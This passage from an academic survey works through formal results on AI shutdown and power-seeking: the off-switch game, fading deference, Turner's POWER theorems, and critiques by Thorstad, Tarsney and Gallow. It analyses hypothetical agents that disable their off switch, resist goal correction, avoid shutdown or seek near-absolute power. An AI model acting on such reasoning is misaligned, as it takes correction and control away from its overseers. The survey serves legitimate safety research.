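They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the plan's worth U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows a plan worth U. The advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

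Δ = σ² 𝔼[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human is much more likely to allow better plans. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it equally often but at random.

Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, as designers might do to strengthen its deference, made it less useful in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

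### Deference that fades

Let p be the robot's probability that the plan is good and e the human's probability of making a mistake, with the payoffs still 10 and −10. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, so deferring is better exactly when 1 − p is greater than e. The robot therefore defers as long as it thinks the plan is more likely to be bad than the human is to make a mistake. If the human errs one time in ten, the robot stops deferring once it is more than 90 percent sure the plan is good. At 95 percent, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 8.5.

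A robot that studies people will usually become more certain of what they want. Once it has learned all it can, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer, a problem critics call **fully updated deference**. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already proved that, in the limiting case, a robot certain of the human's utility will defer only to a human who never errs.

They also acknowledged that the robot in their model can learn about its objective only from the human's decision about the switch. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself. Suppose the robot could find out with certainty whether its plan was good. Finding out and then choosing would be worth 6, while deferring to a human who errs one time in ten would be worth 5. This robot keeps both "go" and "stop" available, as an agent that values flexibility should, but it takes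 the choice between them away from the human.

If the robot's beliefs are sound, one can reasonably reply that a robot that is justifiably 95 percent sure helps the human by not asking, and that nobody should want it to defer at the human's expense. But the operators need the off switch most when the robot has ruled out the truth from the start, as the agent does in Soares and colleagues' drug example, and more evidence will not correct that mistake.

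### Misleading signals

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that even a little human error can be enough to stop an AI from deferring to a human. A robot assistant, Rob, must decide whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5, because there is a 90 percent chance that she wants the hotel, in which case it is worth 45 on average.

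Suppose that with a small probability ε her answer is the opposite of what she really wants, perhaps because Rob misheard or because she is deceiving herself. The value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2 percent. In the earlier example, deferring was worthwhile at error rates of up to 40 percent, because the robot was much less sure of its plan. Neth notes that for any error rate above zero, there is some level of confidence at which the robot stops deferring.

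Rob satisfies the assumptions of Good's theorem here, so hearing Alice's answer would never leave Rob worse off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem, but deferring also means giving up the option of overruling her. If her answers are wrong 2 percent of the time, hearing her answer and then choosing is worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. Doing what she says is worth only 39.68.

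The difference is small, so a modest penalty for bypassing Alice would make Rob ask. But the designers would have to know how large to make the penalty, and Rob would still have a reason to look for ways around it, much like the toaster with a refrigerating element. Neth also considers the objection that Rob is right not to defer when Alice's answers are unreliable. Whether Rob is right depends on its prior, the probabilities it assigns before hearing from her. Designers turned to uncertainty because they could not write down the right reward function, and Neth argues that the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down. The stakes can also be much higher than in the hotel example. Neth repeats Russell's example of a robot with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough, it will go ahead without asking.

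Neth's other objection is that an AI agent might not value learning at all. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may refuse free information because it could be misleading. Even an ordinary expected-utility maximizer can have reason to refuse if it gives some probability to failing to update by Bayes's rule. A realistic agent probably should allow for that failure, since exact updating is computationally intractable in general. This objection shows that refusals are possible but gives little evidence of how common they would be, so the argument from misleading signals seems more serious, especially since people often misstate what they want.

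### Preferences that people cannot rank

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies assistance games, in which a robot tries to maximize a human's utility and must learn what that utility is. The off-switch game is one example. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treated the robot's ignorance as a move by Nature, which picks the value of the robot's plan at random. Benavoli and colleagues object that this analysis represents irrational people as minimizing their own utility, and that its robot never learns from them. In their version, the human sends the robot a message about their preferences and may make mistakes because of limited cognitive ability, though some apparent mistakes come from forcing people to choose. They prove that the robot will stay under human supervision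 only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the human's utility.

The human may also find two plans incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Developers of language models commonly ask people to pick the better of two answers, without letting them say they can't compare them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose in this way can look irrational, because they may choose differently the next time. If one choice in five were between incomparable plans, and the human settled those by tossing a coin, a robot that assumed a complete ranking might infer an error rate of 10 percent. In the example above, it would then stop deferring when it was 90 percent sure of its plan, though the human had made no mistakes. The proposed remedy is to let the robot represent incomplete preferences. This prevents the robot from mistaking incomparability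 for error, but it could still become too confident about plans that people can compare.

Benavoli and colleagues propose a stricter rule for shutdown itself. The robot should compare its options first by whether they comply with a shutdown instruction, and only then by how well they accomplish the task, so that no gain on the task could justify evading shutdown. They call this kind of utility "non-Archimedean" because one consideration counts infinitely more than another. They also want the preference for shutdown to depend on what the human has said, so that the robot has no general preference for being off, and they admit that such a preference is hard to learn from data. If the proposal works, the robot accepts shutdown because compliance comes first in its ranking, not because it prefers to keep its options open.

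### Options for whom

Some contributors to AI safety forums hope that advanced AI will show restraint out of self-interest. They argue that an AI that cannot predict what it will need should avoid closing off possible futures, and should therefore preserve people, who are a source of new ideas. They are often right that such an AI should keep its options open, for the reasons Arrow and Fisher gave. But in this calculation an option has value only because the AI may use it later, so options that only people can use have no value.

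In the off-switch game, the robot defers because its payoff is the human's utility. Suppose instead that a plan is worth 10 to the robot whatever the human thinks of it, and that the human will allow it with probability 0.6. Deferring then has an expected value of 6, while acting without permission is worth 10, so the robot disables the switch. A robot that valued only its own options would have even more reason to resist.

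The AI might still have a reason to keep people around because it could learn from them, but that is a reason to watch them rather than obey them. Other gains could also outweigh it. In the road example, the prospect of new information made waiting worth 4. If building at once had been worth 5, the planner should have cut down the forest.

The argument gives an AI even less reason to accept correction. Good's theorem assumes that learning leaves the utility function unchanged, so it doesn't support the argument's claim that an AI's uncertainty about its own future goals is another reason to keep options open. If operators replace a robot's goal of moving boxes with one of arranging flowers, the robot learns nothing new about moving boxes. Judged by its current goal, the change is a loss, so the robot has a reason to prevent it. An AI that doesn't yet know which plan it will favor also has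 a reason to gather money and energy.

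## Turner's theorems on keeping options open

An AI that doesn't yet know which plan it will favor has a reason to keep its options open. Turner's theorems show that most agents that know exactly what they want will also start by moving toward the larger set of options, because whatever an agent wants is more likely to be in a large set than in a small one.

Suppose a robot stands in a hallway with two doors, each of which locks behind it. The left door leads to a room with one workbench and the right door to a room with three. The robot will go to one bench and stay there forever, collecting that bench's reward at every step. The four rewards are independent random numbers, equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The robot knows all four and cares only about its long-run average reward, so nothing on the way to the bench matters.

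The expected reward behind the left door is 1/2. Behind the right door, the robot can take the best of three rewards. The expected maximum of n such rewards is n/(n + 1), so the expected reward there is 3/4. Each of the four benches is equally likely to be the best, so the right door is optimal with probability 3/4. This probability equals the expected reward behind the right door only because the rewards are uniform.

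### Visit distributions and POWER

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes that have finitely many states, and they leave the reward function open. A **policy** is a rule that picks an action in every state. Following a policy from a state s produces a **visit distribution**, which lists how much time the agent spends in each state and gives later visits less weight:

f(γ) = Σ_{t ≥ 0} γᵗ 𝔼[e_{s_t}].

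Here γ is the discount factor, s_t is the state at step t, and e_{s_t} is a list with a 1 for that state and a 0 for every other state. If γ is 0.9 and the robot goes through the left door, the hallway gets a weight of 1, the left room 0.9, and the bench 0.81 + 0.729 + …, or 8.1. The policy's value under a reward function is the sum of each state's weight times its reward.

The set of all visit distributions available from s, written F(s), represents the agent's options there. It has one member in the left room and three in the right room. **POWER** measures how much an agent could achieve with those options, averaged over a distribution of reward functions:

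POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) 𝔼_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V*_R(s, γ) is the attainable value of goal R from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over already being there. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the right room, the best bench pays 3/4 per step on average, which is worth 3/4 × 9, or 6.75, with discounting. Multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives a POWER of 3/4. The left room has a POWER of 1/2, and so does a shutdown state with no way out.

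One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, pushing a chair aside, which the agent can undo in one step, changes POWER by at most 0.01, while breaking a vase may reduce it by much more.

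POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal, which sometimes gives odd results. For example, it implies that you have the power to win the lottery, because there is a policy under which you buy the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version that averages over what the agent would achieve with the policies it knows. If an agent has five possible final states but doesn't know how to reach two of them, its POWER under this version is 3/4 instead of 5/6.

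### What "most" means

These numbers depend on the distribution of reward functions. If the only reward function gives 1 to the left bench and 0 to everything else, the left room has a POWER of 1 and the right room has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on the distribution, so they counted permutations.

The **orbit** of a reward function is the set of reward functions made by assigning its values to the states in every possible order. Rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0 can be assigned to four benches in 24 orders. The 10 is behind the left door in 6 of them and behind the right door in 18. This three-to-one ratio holds for any four different numbers, so it doesn't depend on the uniform distribution.

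Turner and colleagues compare this count to a vote. One option beats another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many copies rank it strictly higher as rank it strictly lower. They extend this definition to distributions of reward functions by permuting the whole distribution. Unlike the everyday meaning of "most", the definition allows ties, although the theorems also give conditions that rule out a tie in every orbit. It also counts every copy equally, even if nobody would ever build a robot with that reward function. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some copies than others.

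### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose an agent in state s must choose between actions a and a′. The main proposition that covers all discount factors requires that the visit distributions available after a contain a copy of those available after a′. In other words, swapping the labels of some pairs of states must turn everything the agent could do after a′ into something it could do after a. In the hallway, swapping the left room with the right room and the left bench with one of the right benches turns the only path through the left door into one of the three paths through the right door.

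Given such a copy, the proposition has two parts:

- If the agent cannot get back to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ for most distributions of reward functions.
- If the agent can reach the states that follow a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions (or an equivalent one) in s, then a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal for most distributions.

Both conditions hold in the hallway because the doors lock.

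The proof relies on the swap. If a reward function makes the left door strictly better, the left bench has a higher reward than any bench on the right. The swap moves that highest reward behind the right door and gives the left bench one of the lower rewards, so the right door becomes strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many copies make the right door better as make the left door better.

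The copy requirement is strict. If the right room were one step farther away, no relabeling would match the paths, and an impatient robot might go left to start collecting rewards sooner. Turner and colleagues prove a second theorem for agents that care only about average reward. It compares only the states, or cycles of states, in which the agent can remain, regardless of how it gets there. So for any one state where the agent could stay forever, an optimal agent ends up elsewhere under most reward functions. It might still pause in that state, as a robot might idle for a while in the middle of a room.

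Shutdown is usually a state of this kind, and the agent can't leave it, so the optimal policy for most reward functions avoids shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, being eaten by the nearest ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive gives access to thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards to screens therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though few resemble the game's actual score.

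Turner and colleagues also consider a room with a vase. Breaking the vase at once would strictly reduce the agent's options, so the first proposition suggests that optimal policies tend not to do it. This is consistent with the robot that knocks over a vase to save two steps, because that robot's reward function gives a state the same reward whether the vase is whole or broken, and very few of its permuted copies do. But designers who write a goal about a box do not assign rewards to states at random, so the rarity of such functions among the permuted copies does not show that they are rare in practice.

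Most of these agents spare the vase because doing so leaves more outcomes possible, and most avoid the off switch for the same reason. The mathematics is the same for a broken vase and a robot that is off.

An action that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. For most goals in that example, going to the state with more POWER is a detour. POWER is an average, so a state that is much better for a few goals can have more POWER than a state that is slightly better for many.

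### POWER as the value of a menu

Suppose there are finitely many reward functions and each one, R, has probability p(R). Then

POWER(s, γ) = Σ_R max_{f ∈ F(s)} p(R) ((1 − γ)/γ) (f(γ) − e_s) · r,

where r is the list of rewards under R. This has the same form as the formula in Kreps's theorem on wanting more options. The visit distributions are the items on the menu and the reward functions are the tastes.

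The resemblance to Dekel and colleagues' version is even closer. Subtracting the starting state and rescaling turns a visit distribution into a lottery over states, because its entries then add up to 1. Its value under each reward function is the average reward. If a robot can stay at either of two benches, the option of alternating between them adds nothing to its POWER, because alternating is never better than staying at the better bench. Similarly, a coin toss between steak and chicken adds nothing to a menu that already has both.

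Since POWER has this form, it satisfies Kreps's axioms, including monotonicity. Turner's theorems also compare menus that have no items in common. Monotonicity doesn't rank {steak} against {chicken, fish, salad}, since neither menu contains the other. Turner and colleagues show, by permuting the tastes, that the longer menu is at least as good in most cases, though not all.

### The observer's uncertainty and the agent's

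Each agent in Turner's theorems has only one taste, unlike Kreps's diner, who values a menu by adding up over several. Suppose a robot's reward is 0.9 at the left bench and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 at the three on the right. It goes left, and access to all four benches is worth 0.9 to it, the same as access to the left bench alone. The robot therefore has no strict preference for flexibility, as in the standard model of choice.

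A robot that goes right has no such preference either. Its goal is to reach one particular bench, which happens to be in the larger room. It would make the same choice if the other two benches weren't there, and it would give up nothing to keep them.

An observer who doesn't know the robot's goal would assign a probability of 3/4 to its going right. Likewise, out of 1,000 robots with independently chosen rewards, about 750 will go right. About 250 of those will settle at each of the three benches and never use the other two.

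Now suppose the robot itself doesn't know the rewards, but will learn them after going through a door and before choosing a bench. It values the right door at 3/4 and the left door at 1/2. All 1,000 such robots will go right, and each would give up to 1/4 in reward per step to do so. The same gain from learning made it worth delaying the road through the forest. If the robot were never going to learn the rewards, both doors would be worth 1/2 and it would have no reason to prefer either. POWER therefore describes a single agent's preferences only if that agent is unsure of its own goal and expects to learn it in time to act on it.

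*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes an AI that doesn't know its objective at first and learns it later from a human. Until then, the AI maximizes its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives, which gives it a reason to avoid breaking the vase.

The same uncertainty can make the agent less willing to accept shutdown. If the left door stood for shutdown, about 250 of the 1,000 robots that know their goals would choose it, but none of the uncertain ones would. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, the uncertain robots expect to learn their goals from something other than the human's use of the switch, so they would want to stay on to find out.

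In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) similarly distinguishes two readings of the theorems. On the internal reading, they concern one agent with given beliefs about its reward. Those beliefs already include whatever uncertainty the agent has, so it has no reason to care what would happen if someone permuted them. On the external reading, the theorems concern other ways the agent might have turned out. Thorstad argues that this reading requires the further assumption that designers and training environments could easily have produced one of the permuted goals instead.

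### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents rarely find the best policy, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the results don't require optimality. They depend on whether changing the inputs to a decision procedure can redirect its choices. In the simplest case, a procedure is **retargetable** from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a single permutation of its inputs turns every case in which it favors A into one in which it favors B.

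Suppose Pac-Man can be eaten by a ghost, get a cherry or get an apple, with rewards of 10, 5 and 0. He chooses the ghost. If we swap the ghost's reward with the cherry's or the apple's, he chooses to live. Every assignment of rewards that leads to his death has two counterparts that lead to his survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove more generally that if n permutations each change the choice from A to B, and always produce distinct results, then at least n times as many assignments favor B as favor A in each orbit, which is the set of all permuted versions of an assignment.

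In the hallway, n is 3. The ratio stays the same if the robot always picks the bench with the lowest reward, and a robot that picks a bench at random also goes right three times in four. Neither robot is trying to keep options open or even to do well. A robot that always goes left regardless of its rewards is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The result also depends on whether the procedure chooses among actions or final outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts on a platform with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four were fatal. An agent that chose its first action by the reward for that action alone would die under most assignments of rewards. An agent that chose among final outcomes would usually climb down, because it can reach far more outcomes if it survives.

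Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are more retargetable. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for playing video games, explores too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing its rewards could not send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably could be redirected by changing its rewards. If the pattern holds, training methods good enough to be useful for a wide range of tasks will also tend to produce agents that seek power. This is a prediction about future systems, which Turner and Tadepalli did not prove.

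### Agents shaped by training

Training is meant to produce particular behavior, so it does not pick goals from an orbit at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask how much difference this makes. They define the **training-compatible goal set** as every reward function under which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behavior. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

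Training doesn't constrain the rewards of states that the agent never visited, so we can permute those rewards and still have a training-compatible goal. Suppose the agent reaches an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or continue. It would receive the reward for shutting down only once, but it could collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly by returning to them. With γ at 0.9, a state that the agent can enter on the next step and never leave counts ten times as much as a single visit.

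If shutdown is optimal, its reward must therefore be higher than that of each such recurring state. Swapping its reward with that of any one of these states makes avoiding shutdown better. If there are n recurring states that the agent values enough in this sense, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 percent.

The proof requires several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list:

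- the agent learns a goal, and training selects it at random from the compatible set;
- there are finitely many states and actions;
- rewards are never negative;
- the agent gives enough weight to the future;
- it cannot get back to any state it visited in training.

Some of these assumptions are restrictive. The proof excludes negative rewards because a robot that loses reward at every step might do best to shut down. The last assumption rules out cases in which the agent would go back for a familiar reward. Random selection seems the most doubtful assumption, because two goals may fit the training data equally well even though training is far more likely to produce one of them.

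### Thorstad's critique and Turner's doubts

Thorstad mainly objects to the step from these theorems to the claim that AI agents will disempower humanity. One of his objections is that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, and counting permutations ignores those choices. He imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most permutations of the correct moral values would rank some other action above helping her, but this gives us no reason to expect a reasonably moral agent to harm her.

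Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar offer a further reply by taking account of what training rewards, but they still treat all goals that fit the training data as equally likely, so the objection still applies in new situations. Thorstad seems right that the theorems can't provide the probabilities needed for a forecast. But they do show that if training leaves an agent's goals in new situations largely unconstrained, its designers should not expect it to accept shutdown by default.

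Another objection is about how states are counted. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Suppose we replace the left bench in the hallway with ten benches, and the robot counts a different breed of sheep at each. The left door is now optimal with probability 10/13, or about 77 percent. If the theorems predict behavior, we can get most agents to retire by building them a Dreamland, and the threat is easy to remove. If an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly, the number of states doesn't predict what it will do.

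A defender could reply that goals learned in practice will rarely depend on the breed of a sheep, but will often depend on whether a box has moved. This is plausible, and it explains why shutdown would usually count as one outcome. But it requires knowing something about the agent's goals, which the theorems were supposed to make unnecessary.

Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is a long way from taking over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney likewise holds that results give only limited support to instrumental convergence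 if they depend on substantial assumptions about goals or environments.

In the 2026 version of the critique, Thorstad adds that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent whose values favor shutdown will shut down, no matter how many permuted copies of those values would favor staying on. This is correct, but compatible with the theorems if we read them as claims about an observer's expectations. It does mean the theorems add nothing once we know the agent's goal.

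Turner's view of the theorems has changed. Critics on AI safety forums objected early on that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would require unlimited computation, and so had little bearing on how trained systems behave. Turner first defended optimal policies as a useful simplification but later conceded that the critics were right. Turner now thinks the theorems apply to goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan, which may differ from the reward function in training. Turner and Tadepalli had already noted that rewards adjust a network during training but do not ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations.

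Turner's dissertation predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Two years later, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner wrote that there was no good evidence that future language models would become an existential risk without being prompted to carry out a large-scale task. Turner was still worried about people building language models into agents and instructing them to complete large projects. In that case, we can learn a good deal about the goal from the instruction, and we can ask directly which options the project requires.

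## Tarsney's ranking of decision problems by power

Turner's theorems on keeping options open apply to agents that collect rewards from the states they pass through. Many goals depend instead on how things end up. A robot told to have the house tidy by midnight succeeds if the house is tidy then, however long it was tidy beforehand. Tarsney drops the assumption that rewards accumulate along the way and asks whether most agents would still prefer power.

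### Decision trees and random goals

In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a **decision tree**. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others the branch is random with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes (at least three). A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might reach. This determines the probability of each outcome, so choosing a strategy amounts to choosing a lottery over outcomes, like the coin toss between chicken and fish. Each branch leaves the agent with a set of lotteries it can still choose from, which is a menu of the kind Dekel and colleagues studied.

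The agent gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and maximizes expected utility. An observer who knows nothing about these utilities can treat them as random. Tarsney calls a utility function **randomly generated** if it comes from a probability distribution with three properties:

- **Symmetric:** swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely.
- **Regular:** every region of possible utility functions, however small, has some probability.
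- **Almost surely non-uniform:** there is zero probability that all outcomes have the same utility, since a system with no preferences hardly counts as an agent.

Independent uniform utilities, like the rewards in the hallway example, satisfy all three. So does a distribution under which nearly every agent values one outcome highly and the rest little. Tarsney wants results that hold for every such distribution.

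As in Turner's theorems, the observer does not know the agent's utilities, but the agent knows them and is certain that they will not change. An agent that expected somebody to change its tastes before it chose from a menu could prefer a smaller menu, like Strotz's planner. Tarsney's results therefore do not cover an agent that expects its operators to correct its goal.

### Four kinds of power

Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, and gives four ways to say that one branch, A, offers a wider range than another, B.

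| Relation | A offers more power than B if | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers all of B's lotteries and more | is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's set | chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A offers all of B's lotteries and more, once we relabel B's outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A |
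| Permuted interiority | B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's set, once we relabel B's outcomes | is more likely to choose A |

Kreps's monotonicity axiom orders menus by inclusion. Suppose one restaurant serves steak and chicken, and another serves steak, chicken and fish. No agent does worse at the second. Agents whose favorite is fish go there, and the rest are indifferent and toss a coin. If every agent has a single favorite, and each dish is equally likely to be it, a random agent goes to the second restaurant with probability 1/3 + (1/2)(2/3) = 2/3.

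The general proof (Proposition 1) is geometric. Since an agent can randomize between strategies, the lotteries a branch offers form a region with no dents or holes. If A offers a lottery outside B's region, a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) separates that lottery from the region, so some utility function ranks the lottery above everything B offers. Slightly different utility functions do too, and by regularity these functions together have nonzero probability. Some agents therefore strictly prefer A, while none strictly prefer B.

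Interiority requires that A improve on B in every direction. Suppose two restaurants both serve all three dishes but make mistakes. At the first, the customer gets the dish they ordered 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. At the second, they get the dish they ordered 90 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent of the time. Every agent with any preference among the dishes does better at the second restaurant, as Proposition 2 implies. An agent that values steak at 1 and the other dishes at 0 would accept up to an 11 percent risk of getting nothing it wants in order to eat there, because 0.89 × 0.9 is slightly more than 0.8. By contrast, a steak lover would accept no risk to have fish added to a reliable menu.

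The permuted relations ignore which outcomes an agent can bring about and consider only how much control it has over them. For example, a restaurant that serves chicken and fish offers more power in this sense than one that serves only steak. Proposition 3 shows that permuted inclusion doesn't always make the more powerful branch more popular. Suppose the first restaurant picks the dish at random, with probabilities of 1/2 for steak, 1/3 for chicken and 1/6 for fish. The second lets the customer choose between two lotteries:

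- steak 1/3, chicken 1/2, fish 1/6;
- steak 1/6, chicken 2/3, fish 1/6.

Swapping the labels "steak" and "chicken" turns the first restaurant's lottery into one of the second's, so the second offers more power. But the chance of fish is the same in every lottery, so agents that prefer steak to chicken go to the first restaurant and those that prefer chicken go to the second. By symmetry, the two groups are equally common. The second restaurant's extra lottery attracts no additional agents, because anyone who would choose it would already have gone there for the other lottery.

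Permuted interiority rules out such ties (Proposition 4). Suppose the first restaurant sends steak 80 percent of the time and chicken and fish 10 percent each. The second sends chicken 80 percent of the time and steak and fish 10 percent each, but lets customers shift a few percentage points from any dish to any other. Agents that strongly prefer steak still go to the first. But agents that only slightly prefer steak to chicken and hate fish go to the second to reduce their chance of fish, which breaks the tie in the second restaurant's favor.

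Tarsney argues that these relations support several items on the usual list of convergent means. A dead agent has only one lottery left. If it could have got the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival offers at least as much power by inclusion. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore the information. This connects the result to Good's theorem. Money or energy may improve an agent's chances whatever it is trying to do, as the more reliable kitchen does, though Tarsney admits this involves a good deal of idealization.

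One could object that these results are trivial. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, remarks that if "power" means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is valuable by definition, but so are free birthday candles. Extra options are also rarely free in practice, because a long menu takes time to read and may make people with shorter menus resentful. Tarsney replies that idealized results can still be informative, just as Good's theorem is informative even though information is almost never free. This seems fair for the first two relations, but they rarely apply, because most real choices close some options and open others.

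### Why no ranking covers every case

A ranking that could compare any two branches would be more useful, but Proposition 5 shows that no such ranking can predict, under every admissible distribution, which branch a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. The first branch lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

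| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 (content with all but one) | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (wants only one) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants to prevent the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. If 99 percent of agents are easy to please, and each outcome is equally likely to be the bad one, nearly all agents choose the first branch. If 99 percent are hard to please, nearly all choose the second. Both distributions are regular if the remaining 1 percent have utilities of every other kind. A complete ranking must place one branch above the other or rank them equally, so it will be wrong for at least one of these distributions.

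In this example, an agent prefers to rule out an outcome exactly when its two middle utilities add up to more than its highest and lowest do. With independent uniform utilities, that happens half the time, and both branches have an average value of 0.6. If we square every utility, so that most outcomes look worse, the averages become 0.42 for ruling out and 0.44 for raising. If we instead subtract those squares from 1, so that most outcomes look better, the averages are 0.78 for ruling out and 0.76 for raising.

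Tarsney considers a measure that doesn't refer to goals. For each set of outcomes, it takes the highest probability the agent could achieve of getting one of them, then averages these probabilities over all the sets. Both branches score about 0.65, so the measure ranks them equally even when 99 percent of agents would choose the same one. This tie depends on the choice to weight every set equally. Weighting single outcomes more heavily would favor the second branch, and weighting sets of three more heavily would favor the first.

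Any numerical measure of options therefore needs weights that do not follow from the idea of power. POWER can compare any two states only because it comes with a distribution of reward functions. Designers who want a robot to maximize or preserve a single number have to decide how much preventing a disaster matters compared with making a success more likely. To do so, they need to know something about which goals are worth protecting, though not which goal is correct.

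They must also decide what counts as one outcome, the same difficulty that Thorstad's Dreamland raises for counting states. Turner once accepted this worry about states, but now answers in *MDPs are not subjective* that the agent's implementation and the dynamics of its task determine the states. This answer works well for a game-playing program with a fixed set of screens. It helps less with a robot that has learned its own way of describing the world, since the designers may not know which outcomes it distinguishes.

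### Near-absolute power

The gaps in the ranking matter less when an agent could bring about nearly any outcome. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery, so no other branch is better than one that gives it absolute power, whatever its utility function. Expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change, so being able to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty is almost as attractive.

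How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on its alternatives. Suppose it can either take the first branch above, which lets it rule out one outcome, or gamble on absolute power and get its worst outcome if it fails. The agent that wants only one outcome has an expected utility of 1/3 without gambling, so it would accept up to a two-thirds chance of failure. The agent that is content with all but one outcome has an expected utility of 1 without gambling, so it would accept no risk. Tarsney similarly concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless their prospects without it were already very good or seeking it required them to give up a great deal. If future AI agents live in a world where nobody can get close to absolute power, the results are much less useful for predicting what they will do.

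In Tarsney's sense, one person can have power without reducing anyone else's. If several friends order a pizza together and each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. But once people want different things and stop deferring, one of them can guarantee an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. If an AI had near-absolute power over matters where people disagreed with it, those people would have very little power over the same matters.

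### More choices, but not survival

Gallow also studies an agent with random desires, an AI called Sia, and asks which choices instrumental rationality makes more likely. In a single decision between two actions, Sia's desires are as likely to favor one as the other, whatever the actions lead to. With three or more actions, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, because a gamble's value is an average over several outcomes, which makes it less likely to be the highest.

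A preference for more choices appears when decisions come in sequence. Suppose Sia sees five prizes, one per day, and can either take the current prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If each prize is equally likely to be Sia's favorite, Sia waits on the first day four times in five. This holds whether Sia commits to a whole plan at the start or works backward from what it will want later.

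The same bias can lead Sia to risk its life. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and the others all start with roulette, so if Sia commits to a plan at the start, it is much more likely to play. Tarsney's argument for survival is compatible with this, because it assumes that a living agent has every option a dead one has, and usually more. In Gallow's game, the safe option keeps Sia alive but leaves it no further choices.

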